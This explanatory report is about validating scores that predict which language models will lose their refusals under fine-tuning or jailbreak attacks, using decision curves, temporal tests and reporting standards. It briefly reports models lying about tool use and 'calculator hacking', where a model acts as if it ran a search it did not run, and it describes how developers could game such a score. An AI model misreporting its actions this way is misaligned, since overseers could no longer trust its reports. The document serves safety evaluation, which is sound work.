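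Good ranking is not enough once somebody sets a cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues describe two British scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers tested on two million patients. The scores ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and a slightly better 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. But the Framingham score overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice as many as the 110 selected by QRISK2.

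Ranking models across families also depends on calibration. If a score overestimates the risk of every Llama model but is accurate for every Qwen model, it can order each family perfectly, but the auditor's list of the ten riskiest models may consist mostly of Llama models that are less risky than Qwen models left off it. Comparing expected and observed failures by family would reveal this, so even an auditor who needs only a ranking should make the comparison.

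An auditor without a fixed quota also has to decide how far down the list to go. That depends on how likely the next model is to break, which a ranking cannot show.

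## Deciding whether the score beats testing every model

How far down the list an auditor should go depends on the cost of a full test and the harm an undetected fragile model would do. *Decision curve analysis* (Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, 2006) introduced a method of the same name that combines the two in one number, net benefit. Besides the test results, the method needs only one judgment from the decision-maker.

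That judgment is the threshold probability, the predicted risk at which an auditor would fully test a model. An auditor who would test up to five models to find a fragile one has a threshold of 1/5, or 20%. They accept up to four unnecessary tests for each fragile model found, so they consider a miss four times as bad as an unnecessary test. At a threshold of 5% a miss is 19 times as bad, and at 1% it is 99 times as bad. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) gives the general formula for the threshold as C/(B + C), where B is the benefit of testing a fragile model and C is the cost of testing a robust one.

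The formula for net benefit uses the same exchange rate:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of fragile models the score flags, FP is the number of robust models it flags, N is the total number of models, and t is the threshold. Flagging no models has a net benefit of 0. A score is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than both 0 and the net benefit of flagging every model.

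### A worked example

Suppose an assessor attacks 100 models and compares the results with the score's flags.

| | Fragile | Robust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 58 | 64 |
| **Total** | **30** | **70** | **100** |

At a threshold of 20%, the weight on a false alarm, t/(1 − t), is 0.25. The score's net benefit is 0.24 − 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.21, and that of flagging every model is 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the score is better. At 5%, a false alarm counts 1/19 as much as finding a fragile model, and flagging every model has the higher net benefit.

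| Threshold | Score | Flag all | Flag none | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.293 | 0 | Flag all |
| 5% | 0.234 | 0.263 | 0 | Flag all |
| 9.4% | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0 | Score and flag all tie |
| 20% | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0 | Score |
| 50% | 0.120 | −0.400 | 0 | Score |
| 70% | −0.040 | −1.333 | 0 | Flag none |

The same comparison is possible without the formula. If only flagged models get a full test, using the score avoids 58 unnecessary tests but misses six fragile models. If a miss is as bad as four unnecessary tests, the net benefit is 58 − (6 × 4) = 34 tests. If a miss is as bad as 19, the net benefit is 58 − (6 × 19) = −56 tests, so testing every model is better.

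Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves a rule for finding the thresholds at which the ranking of the policies changes. A score beats flagging every model only if the share of fragile models among those it leaves unflagged is below the threshold. Here that share is 6/64, or 9.4%. The score beats flagging nothing only if the share of fragile models among those it flags is above the threshold. Here that share is 24/36, or 67%.

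A test can catch most cases and still be less useful than treating everyone as high-risk. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a marker for aggressive prostate cancer that is high in 22 of the 25 men who have the disease. The other three are among the 28 men with low levels, so a man with a low level still has about an 11% chance of having it. A doctor who would biopsy anyone with a risk of at least 10% should ignore the marker and biopsy all the men.

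The example score either flags a model or doesn't. If a score gives probabilities instead, the assessor flags every model at or above a threshold, recounts at each threshold, and plots the results as a decision curve. A well-calibrated score shouldn't do much worse than flagging every model, but one that underestimates risk can. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a prostate cancer score that did worse than biopsying every man with a raised blood test result, because its predicted risks were too low.

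### Low thresholds and high failure rates

Safety decisions usually call for low thresholds. Nobody can recall released weights, so a developer might reasonably consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 1%. At that threshold, the example score is clearly worse than testing every model, even though it finds 80% of the fragile models and costs almost nothing to run.

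A better score might win at a threshold of 1%, but showing this would take a very large study. The score would win only if fewer than one in 100 of the models it leaves unflagged were fragile. By the formula used earlier for families, establishing this with 95% confidence would take 299 independent unflagged models, all of which held. A threshold of 5% would need 59 such models, and a threshold of 20% would need 14.

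The crossover in the example is uncertain too. With six fragile models among 64, the 95% interval for the fragile share runs from about 4% to 19%, even if the models are independent. A developer with a threshold of 10% therefore can't be confident which policy is better.

Vickers and colleagues argue in their 2019 guide that such intervals matter less than people think. They say someone choosing between two buses should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. They accept that intervals help show whether more research is needed, and a fragility assessor can usually do that research by attacking more models. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives methods for calculating the intervals and correcting a decision curve for overfitting.

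A score also has little to offer when almost every model is fragile. If 95 of 100 models break, even a perfect score can save only five unnecessary tests. At a threshold of 20%, missing two fragile models outweighs saving all five tests. If every model breaks, as all 21 did in TamperBench under the worst attack, no score can beat flagging every model. When fragile models are rare, the score usually has to beat flagging none. Flagging every model and flagging none have equal net benefit when the threshold equals the share of fragile models, which is 30% in the earlier example.

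### What happens to a flagged model

Choosing a threshold requires knowing what action a flag will lead to, because the same score may be useful for one action and harmful for another.

| User | Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releasing weights | Withhold the weights | The public loses a safe model | A fragile model that nobody can recall |
| Company hosting a model | Add safeguards, such as filters and monitoring | Computation, and some harmless requests blocked | Misuse until the company notices |
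| Auditor | Order full testing | Hundreds of attack runs | A fragile model that nobody has tested |
| Company choosing a model to fine-tune | Pick another model | A slightly less suitable model | A product that stops refusing harmful requests |

The company choosing a model may have a low threshold even if a miss would do only moderate harm, because it can easily switch to a similar model. But switching helps only if the other model is less fragile, so the company should compare the candidates' risks as well as check whether any is flagged.

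The threshold also depends on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, it is worth giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. Likewise, if safeguards cost 1% as much as the harm from a fragile model, a host's threshold for adding them should be a 2% risk if they prevent half the harm and a 10% risk if they prevent a tenth.

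Users can't answer these questions from the decision curve. Kerr and colleagues point out that the data behind it contain only predictions and outcomes, with no information about how bad a miss or a false alarm would be.

### The cost of the full test

When the action is a full test, the threshold is the cost of the test divided by the cost of a miss. Suppose a full test costs $5,000 and always finds a fragile model in time to prevent the harm. The table applies this to the 100 models in the example.

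| Policy | Total cost if a miss costs $25,000 (threshold 20%) | Total cost if a miss costs $100,000 (threshold 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Test the 36 flagged models | $330,000 | $780,000 |
| Test none | $750,000 | $3,000,000 |

Cheaper testing makes the score less useful. The staged plan needs about a fifth of the runs of a full grid. If it cut the cost of a test from $5,000 to $1,000, the threshold for a $25,000 miss would fall from 20% to 4%. Testing every model would then cost $100,000, compared with $186,000 for testing only the flagged ones. The staged plan might miss some fragile models that the full grid would find, but that limitation applies to both options because flagged models would get the same test.

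If the action is to withhold a model, a developer could base the decision on either the score or the full test. To compare them fairly, the developer subtracts the burden of running each from its net benefit. Vickers and colleagues estimate this burden by asking how many tests someone would run, at most, to find one case if the test were perfect. A doctor who would order at most 30 such scans to find one cancer would subtract 1/30, or about 0.033.

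In the example, a perfect full test has a net benefit of 0.30 before subtracting the burden of running it, compared with 0.21 for the score at a threshold of 20%. The full test is better unless that burden exceeds 0.09, meaning the developer would be willing to run no more than 11 full tests to find one fragile model. A developer with one checkpoint to release will rarely set the limit that low, and should normally run the full test.

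The assessor can calculate the net benefit of the simple predictors described earlier in the same way, and plot all the curves together.

### Using the score to set the order of testing

A score that is too unreliable to clear any model can still help an auditor decide which models to test first. If the auditor tests all 100 models in random order, each fragile model is found after about 50 tests on average. If the auditor tests the flagged models first, the average falls to about 28. The auditor reaches the six unflagged fragile models later but still finds them.

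The score can help even at a low threshold if the auditor cannot test every model. Suppose the threshold is 5%, where testing all 100 models would be best, but there is only enough money for 20 full tests. A random sample of 20 flagged models would include about 13 fragile ones, while a random sample of 20 from the whole list would include six. The net benefit would be 0.130 for the flagged sample and 0.053 for the sample from the whole list, compared with 0.263 for testing every model.

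In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate net benefit under such limits. A limit forces the auditor to act as if the threshold were higher, as *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) explains, but it doesn't make a miss less harmful. The auditor should therefore describe the other 80 models as untested. If a customer or regulator treats a low score as a pass, they are using the score to clear models, and it has to meet the stricter standard.

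The auditor should also test some randomly chosen unflagged models to avoid the self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier. The share of these models that break determines whether the score could ever replace testing every model.

### Number needed to harm

Epidemiologists also turn risks into counts using the number needed to harm, which is the number of people exposed to something for each extra person it harms. It equals 1 divided by the increase in risk. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applies this measure to scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work by splitting up tasks or adding review steps.

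Gringras gave six leading models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, in a mostly preregistered study with 60,112 scored responses. Four benchmarks tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%, which is one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 questions (a number needed to harm of 1/0.073). The other two scaffolds had numbers needed to harm of 119 and 133.

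The figure of 14 is an average, and the "unsafe" answers behind it include wrong answers to factual questions. The map-reduce scaffold also usually left the multiple-choice options out of the calls that worked on each part. In a smaller test with five models, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none for the fifth. The scaffold's effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave one extra unsafe answer for every six or seven questions, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with the scaffold than without it.

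The number needed to harm, here the number of harmful requests per extra harmful answer, can help estimate the harm done when the score misses a fragile model. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training Qwen-2.5-7B on 5,000 harmless examples raised its compliance with harmful requests by 1.8 percentage points with LoRA and by 50.6 with full fine-tuning. The number needed to harm was therefore about 56 with LoRA and about two with full fine-tuning. If the model received 10,000 harmful requests a month, it would give about 180 extra harmful answers after LoRA and about 5,060 after full fine-tuning.

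### Objections

Many people doubt that anyone can state a threshold for catastrophic harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that risk estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions, and that few organisations put AI risk thresholds into practice. Companies' safety frameworks focus on a model's capabilities, which don't show how likely or severe the harm would be. In established risk management, organisations decide how much risk they will accept before they assess it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that emerging AI practices may undermine that process.

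Decision curves reduce this problem because they need only a range of thresholds. In the 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues, a urologist rejects biopsy thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and thresholds above 20%, because few patients would refuse a biopsy at that risk. A developer who considers anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable doesn't need to narrow the range, because testing every model beats the example score throughout it. If the range were 5% to 20%, the two sides could narrow their argument to whether missing a fragile model is more than about ten times as bad as an unnecessary test. If they can't agree, the score's benefit is unproven, and testing every model is the safer choice.

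A developer who uses a score to decide which models to release is applying a cut-off, even if they never state it, and that cut-off implies a view of how bad a miss is.

The objection about third parties is harder to answer. A patient bears the harm from both a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy. A false alarm about a model hurts the developer through delays and lost sales, but most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. Suppose the developer loses 1 unit from a false alarm and 4 from a miss, and the public loses another 95 from a miss. The developer's threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, at which the example score looks useful. If everyone's losses are counted, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and the developer should test every model. Someone who doesn't profit from the release, such as a regulator, should set the range of thresholds or at least approve it.

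Net benefit also counts every fragile model equally, although one may have a thousand users and another 100 million. Kerr and colleagues stress that a decision curve assumes the same expected benefit and cost for every case. If harm grows in proportion to users and a full test costs the same for every model, a model with ten times as many users should have one-tenth the threshold. An auditor who uses a 20% threshold for an ordinary model would then use 2% for the more popular one. In the example, 9.4% of unflagged models are fragile, so the auditor should test the popular model even if it isn't flagged.

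Kerr and colleagues recommend drawing separate curves for groups with different costs. Separate curves can also help when the score works better in some model families than in others. Suppose 24 of the 64 unflagged models are Gemmas, and five of those are fragile, compared with one of the other 40. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.227 if the assessor uses the score for every model and 0.222 if they test every model. It rises to 0.256 if they test all the Gemmas and use the score for the rest. The assessor would need to confirm this on new models, because a family can look bad by chance.

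Weighting by use works less well for open weights, because nobody knows before release how many people will download them. It also fails for attackers who can choose among models. If 30 equally capable models are fragile and the score flags 24, an attacker can use one of the other six, so withholding the 24 may prevent very little harm. Net benefit would still count all 24 as successes. It is a better guide to accidental damage, such as companies weakening refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, where catching each fragile model prevents some harm regardless of what happens to the others.

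## Checking the score on later models and reporting the result

The tests described so far use existing models, so whoever designed the score or chose the models may have already seen their attack results. Temporal validation avoids this by freezing the score and then testing it on models released later.

### Predictions made in advance

A fragility score needs a model's weights, so nobody can compute it for a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can score its own checkpoint before release. Anyone else has to publish the method first and apply it to new models as they come out:

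1. Freeze the score, its conversion to probabilities, the cut-off and the event, and publish them with a date.
2. Write down which future models will count, such as every chat model of 3 to 32 billion parameters released in the next 12 months together with its base model.
3. Score each model as soon as possible and publish its predicted risk before attacking it. A developer who can't yet reveal a model can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that later proves nobody changed the prediction.
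4. Attack every model on the list, including those the score rates as safe, without telling the attackers the scores.
5. Publish every comparison, and name any models that the score could not handle.

Checking the score on later models is the hardest test to pass by accident, because the developer cannot adjust the score, the event or the list of models to fit results that don't exist yet. If five of ten new models break, a useless score has a 7.5% chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.80 or more. That chance rises to 47% if the developer sees the results first and picks the best of eight independent useless scores.

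A score can still pass without being much use. If each developer's new models behave like its old ones, a score that only reflects who developed the model will do well. The study should therefore compare the score with a no-change forecast, which assumes that a developer's new models will break as often as its last ones did.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

None of the four published fragility measures has gone through such a test. The nearest working example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new models would misbehave in ordinary use. They predicted ordinary misbehavior rather than fragility under attack, but their study design can also be used to test a fragility score.

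The team took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Grader models then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about tools. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. After release, the same graders checked the new model's real replies.

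For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses in advance:

- **The forecasts would beat a no-change forecast based on the previous model, GPT-5.2.** The results did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66).
- **They would beat forecasts based on prompts that had caused misbehaviour before.** The simulation did better in six of the nine categories where this comparison was possible (p = 0.047). The team had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat this as confirmation.
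- **No new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about three in 100,000 replies.** The team's audit found none, although this assumes that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs, each consisting of one category and one release. Only the 20 pairs for GPT-5.4 came from blinded forecasts, and the other 40 came from a retrospective analysis of two earlier releases.

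The correlation can be this high even though the simulation failed to beat the no-change forecast, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. A forecast gets a high correlation if it predicts that fabricated facts are common and extremist content is rare, and the previous model's rates already contain that information. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the actual rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

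To beat the no-change forecast, the simulation also had to predict how the rates would change. The table gives the rates for six of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
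| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The correlation between predicted and actual changes on the same scale is only 0.39 across all 20 categories, but 0.73 if calculator hacking is excluded. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A fragility score computed on raw prompts could be wrong for a similar reason if people use the model in its chat format.

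Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These main forecasts were therefore blinded, but made after the release. The team later found that GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been entered as 74 instead of 268, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The p-value for the first hypothesis was 0.64 with the March forecasts, 0.20 with the April ones and 0.66 after the corrections. The team reports all three, as a fragility study should. Having a second person check the comparison figures before anyone sees the outcomes would be better still.

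### Why scores decay

A score that passes a temporal test may stop working a year later. There are at least four likely causes.

| Change | Why the score may fail |
|---|---|
| New architecture | The same score may correspond to a different risk |
| Reasoning mode | The model may decide whether to refuse while it reasons, after the point where the score reads its activations |
| New safety training | Refusals may depend on something the score doesn't measure |
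| New attack | More models break than the score predicts, and perhaps in a different order |

A new attack can make the predicted probabilities wrong without changing the ranking, and an assessor who tracks only the AUROC would miss this. For example, if the attack adds 1.25 to every model's log-odds of breaking, a model with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of 28%, and one with a predicted risk of 30% has an actual risk of 60%.

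Failures of this kind can also go unnoticed. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. They trained a classifier on one set of embeddings and then altered the embeddings to imitate an update to the model. The AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. It was over 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes.

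The study did not test any real updates. It describes the change that broke the classifier as a rotation of about one degree, but the printed formula adds noise to each of roughly 900 numbers, which gives about 30 degrees if the noise is random. A change of that size unsurprisingly ruins a classifier, and real updates may do less damage. The finding about confidence is more useful because it means an assessor can't detect a broken classifier by watching its outputs. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining classifiers at every update and checking them against labelled examples.

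The Geometric Fragility Score is less exposed to this problem because its directions are computed afresh from each model's activations. But any cut-off or conversion to probabilities still comes from older models. A new model with a score of 1.2 would get the same predicted risk as an old model with that score, even if that prediction was no longer accurate. The equivalent of a labelled example here is a model that someone has attacked, so the only reliable check is to attack some new models.

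### Rules for re-testing and updating

An assessor should decide in advance what will trigger a new test.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | Compute the score again, since this is a new checkpoint |
| New generation, architecture, reasoning mode or type of safety training | Attack a sample of the new models before relying on the score for the rest |
| New attack type | Run it on a sample of models that already have scores |
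| 12 months without any of these | Repeat the test on recent releases |

A hosted model may need checks even when its weights stay the same. In OpenAI's data, the rates of many misbehaviours varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated system prompts.

The assessor also needs a rule for when to stop trusting the score. Suppose the score gives each of 12 new models a one-in-three risk of breaking, so about four are expected to break. If the predictions are right and the models are independent, seven or more will break 7% of the time, and eight or more 2% of the time. The assessor could reasonably suspend the score if eight or more break. Related models tend to break together, so the assessor will sometimes suspend a score that still works. A mistaken suspension means some extra attack runs, whereas continuing to use a score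 that no longer works could mean releasing fragile models.

Correcting the intercept may be enough if the ranking still holds, but otherwise the developer has to build a new score. Either way, the updated score should have a new version number and needs its own test on later models. The old version's results should stay public. Otherwise a developer could update the score after every failure and always report a good fit.

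### When developers aim for a low score

A score can also fail because people start to use it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and warned that fixed metrics invite gaming. They cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The mildest form is selection, as when a developer trains ten candidate checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest score. On average, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean of the ten. The chosen model's fragility will average about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean if the score's correlation with fragility among these checkpoints is 0.7, and about 0.3 below if the correlation is 0.2. Selection still reduces fragility in both cases, but by less than it reduces the score.

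Training a model to get a low score could do more damage. In the earlier example of the Geometric Fragility Score, a layer with a separation of 3 between harmful and harmless prompts contributed 1.8. Training that reduced the separation to 1 would cut this contribution to 0.6, but refusals might still be as easy to remove. A developer could also influence the score through its choice of base model for comparison.

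An assessor can test for this by training against the score and then running the attacks:

1. Choose fragile models with high scores from several families.
2. Train one copy of each to lower its score while keeping its refusals and general abilities unchanged.
3. Train a second copy on the same data for the same number of steps, but without rewarding a lower score. Extra training may itself change fragility, and this copy shows by how much.
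4. Attack both copies without telling the attackers which is which.

Suppose training lowers the predicted risk of 20 models from 80% to 20%. If the score tracks something that makes models fragile, about four of the 20 should break, compared with about 16 of the second copies. If about 16 break in both groups, the training changed the score without changing the fragility. If an intermediate number of the trained models break, such as ten, the score fell more than the fragility did.

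A score that fails this test may still work for models whose developers never tried to lower it, so an auditor could use it on past releases. It should not become a condition for release or a selling point. Passing the test shows only that one method of gaming the score failed, and a developer with more time may find another that works.

An auditor can make the score somewhat harder to game by computing it with private prompts, though the score's code should still be public. Attacking a few randomly chosen low-scoring models also helps, because a developer who games the score then risks having its model fail publicly.

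### What a study should report

Medical researchers have two checklists for prediction studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging the quality of a score's development and the risk of bias in its evaluation. A study that openly reports testing its score on only five models can fully satisfy the first checklist and still do badly on the second. The table adapts the main points of both to fragility scores.

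| Topic | What to report | Signs of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Names, families and release dates, the rule for including them, and how they differ from the development cohort | The assessor chose models after seeing results, or only because they were easy to download |
| Score | Version, code, prompts and prompt format, and any limits on access | Someone changed the score after seeing outcomes, or it needs information that is unavailable before release |
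| Outcome | Event, attack, budget, judge and cut-off | The attackers knew the scores, or tried harder on some models |
| Dates | When the team froze the score, made the predictions, ran the attacks and changed the plan | The predictions came after the outcomes |
| Sample size | Numbers of models and families, how many models broke, and the reason for the sample size | Too few fragile or robust models for a useful interval |
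| Missing results | Every failed run and excluded model, with reasons | The assessor dropped models that were hard to score or attack |
| Performance | Ranking, calibration and net benefit with intervals, by family and attack type, and the same for simple predictors | The test models include relatives of the development cohort, or the bootstrap skipped some development steps |
| Updates | Results before and after any correction | The study reports only the corrected version |
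| Openness | Protocol, registration, data, funding and conflicts of interest | Nobody outside the team can repeat the study |

The report should also list the types of attack and model the study did not cover. Only 34% of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed specify which risks they leave out. A buyer who sees a low fragility score with no such list may assume the score covers every attack.

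### What the EU code asks

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has less detailed requirements. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final version in July 2025. Enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

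The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These are three of the four qualities that Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed for EU evaluations. But the chapter sets no minimum number of models, families or attack types for validating a score, so a company could comply with it and still rely on a poorly validated fragility score.

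Three other provisions bear more directly on fragility:

- Companies must test whether their safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking. A score computed without running an attack probably wouldn't meet this requirement alone.
- They must consider the probability that their safeguards will become more or less effective in future. A validated fragility score could help estimate this.
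- They must allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must take into account the past accuracy of similar assessments. A published record of predictions and outcomes would provide that information, and a score without one should get a wide margin.

### Who should run the validation

The score's developer should not run the decisive test. Even an honest team has to make many small choices, such as which models to leave out and how long to keep attacking a model that resists, and it will tend to make them in its own favour. Epic's sepsis model, for example, did worse in outside hospitals than the company had reported. Other groups can also have a stake in the result. A model's developer benefits when its own models get low scores, and a research group with a rival score may want this one to fail.

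The work is best divided among three parties. The score's developer hands over frozen code and answers technical questions. An independent group selects the models and runs the attacks for a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and it must be free to publish a bad result. Someone outside both teams holds the scores until the outcomes are final.

The European Commission chapter provides for some of this. It calls for qualified external evaluators unless a company can't find any or the model is similar to one already judged safe. Evaluators get access to activations where appropriate, and the Geometric Fragility Score requires that access. They would also have to ask for the base model. Companies may not train on evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes the tests harder to game. For evaluators who test a model after its release, the chapter also bans retaliation and normally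 limits any delay in publication to 30 business days.

Outsiders who test a score independently often have worse data than the developer. OpenAI tested its own models with its own graders and private conversations. When it repeated the forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage with fragility scores for open-weight models, since anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, compute the score and run the attacks. To test closed models, they need the developer's cooperation or a regulator that can require it.
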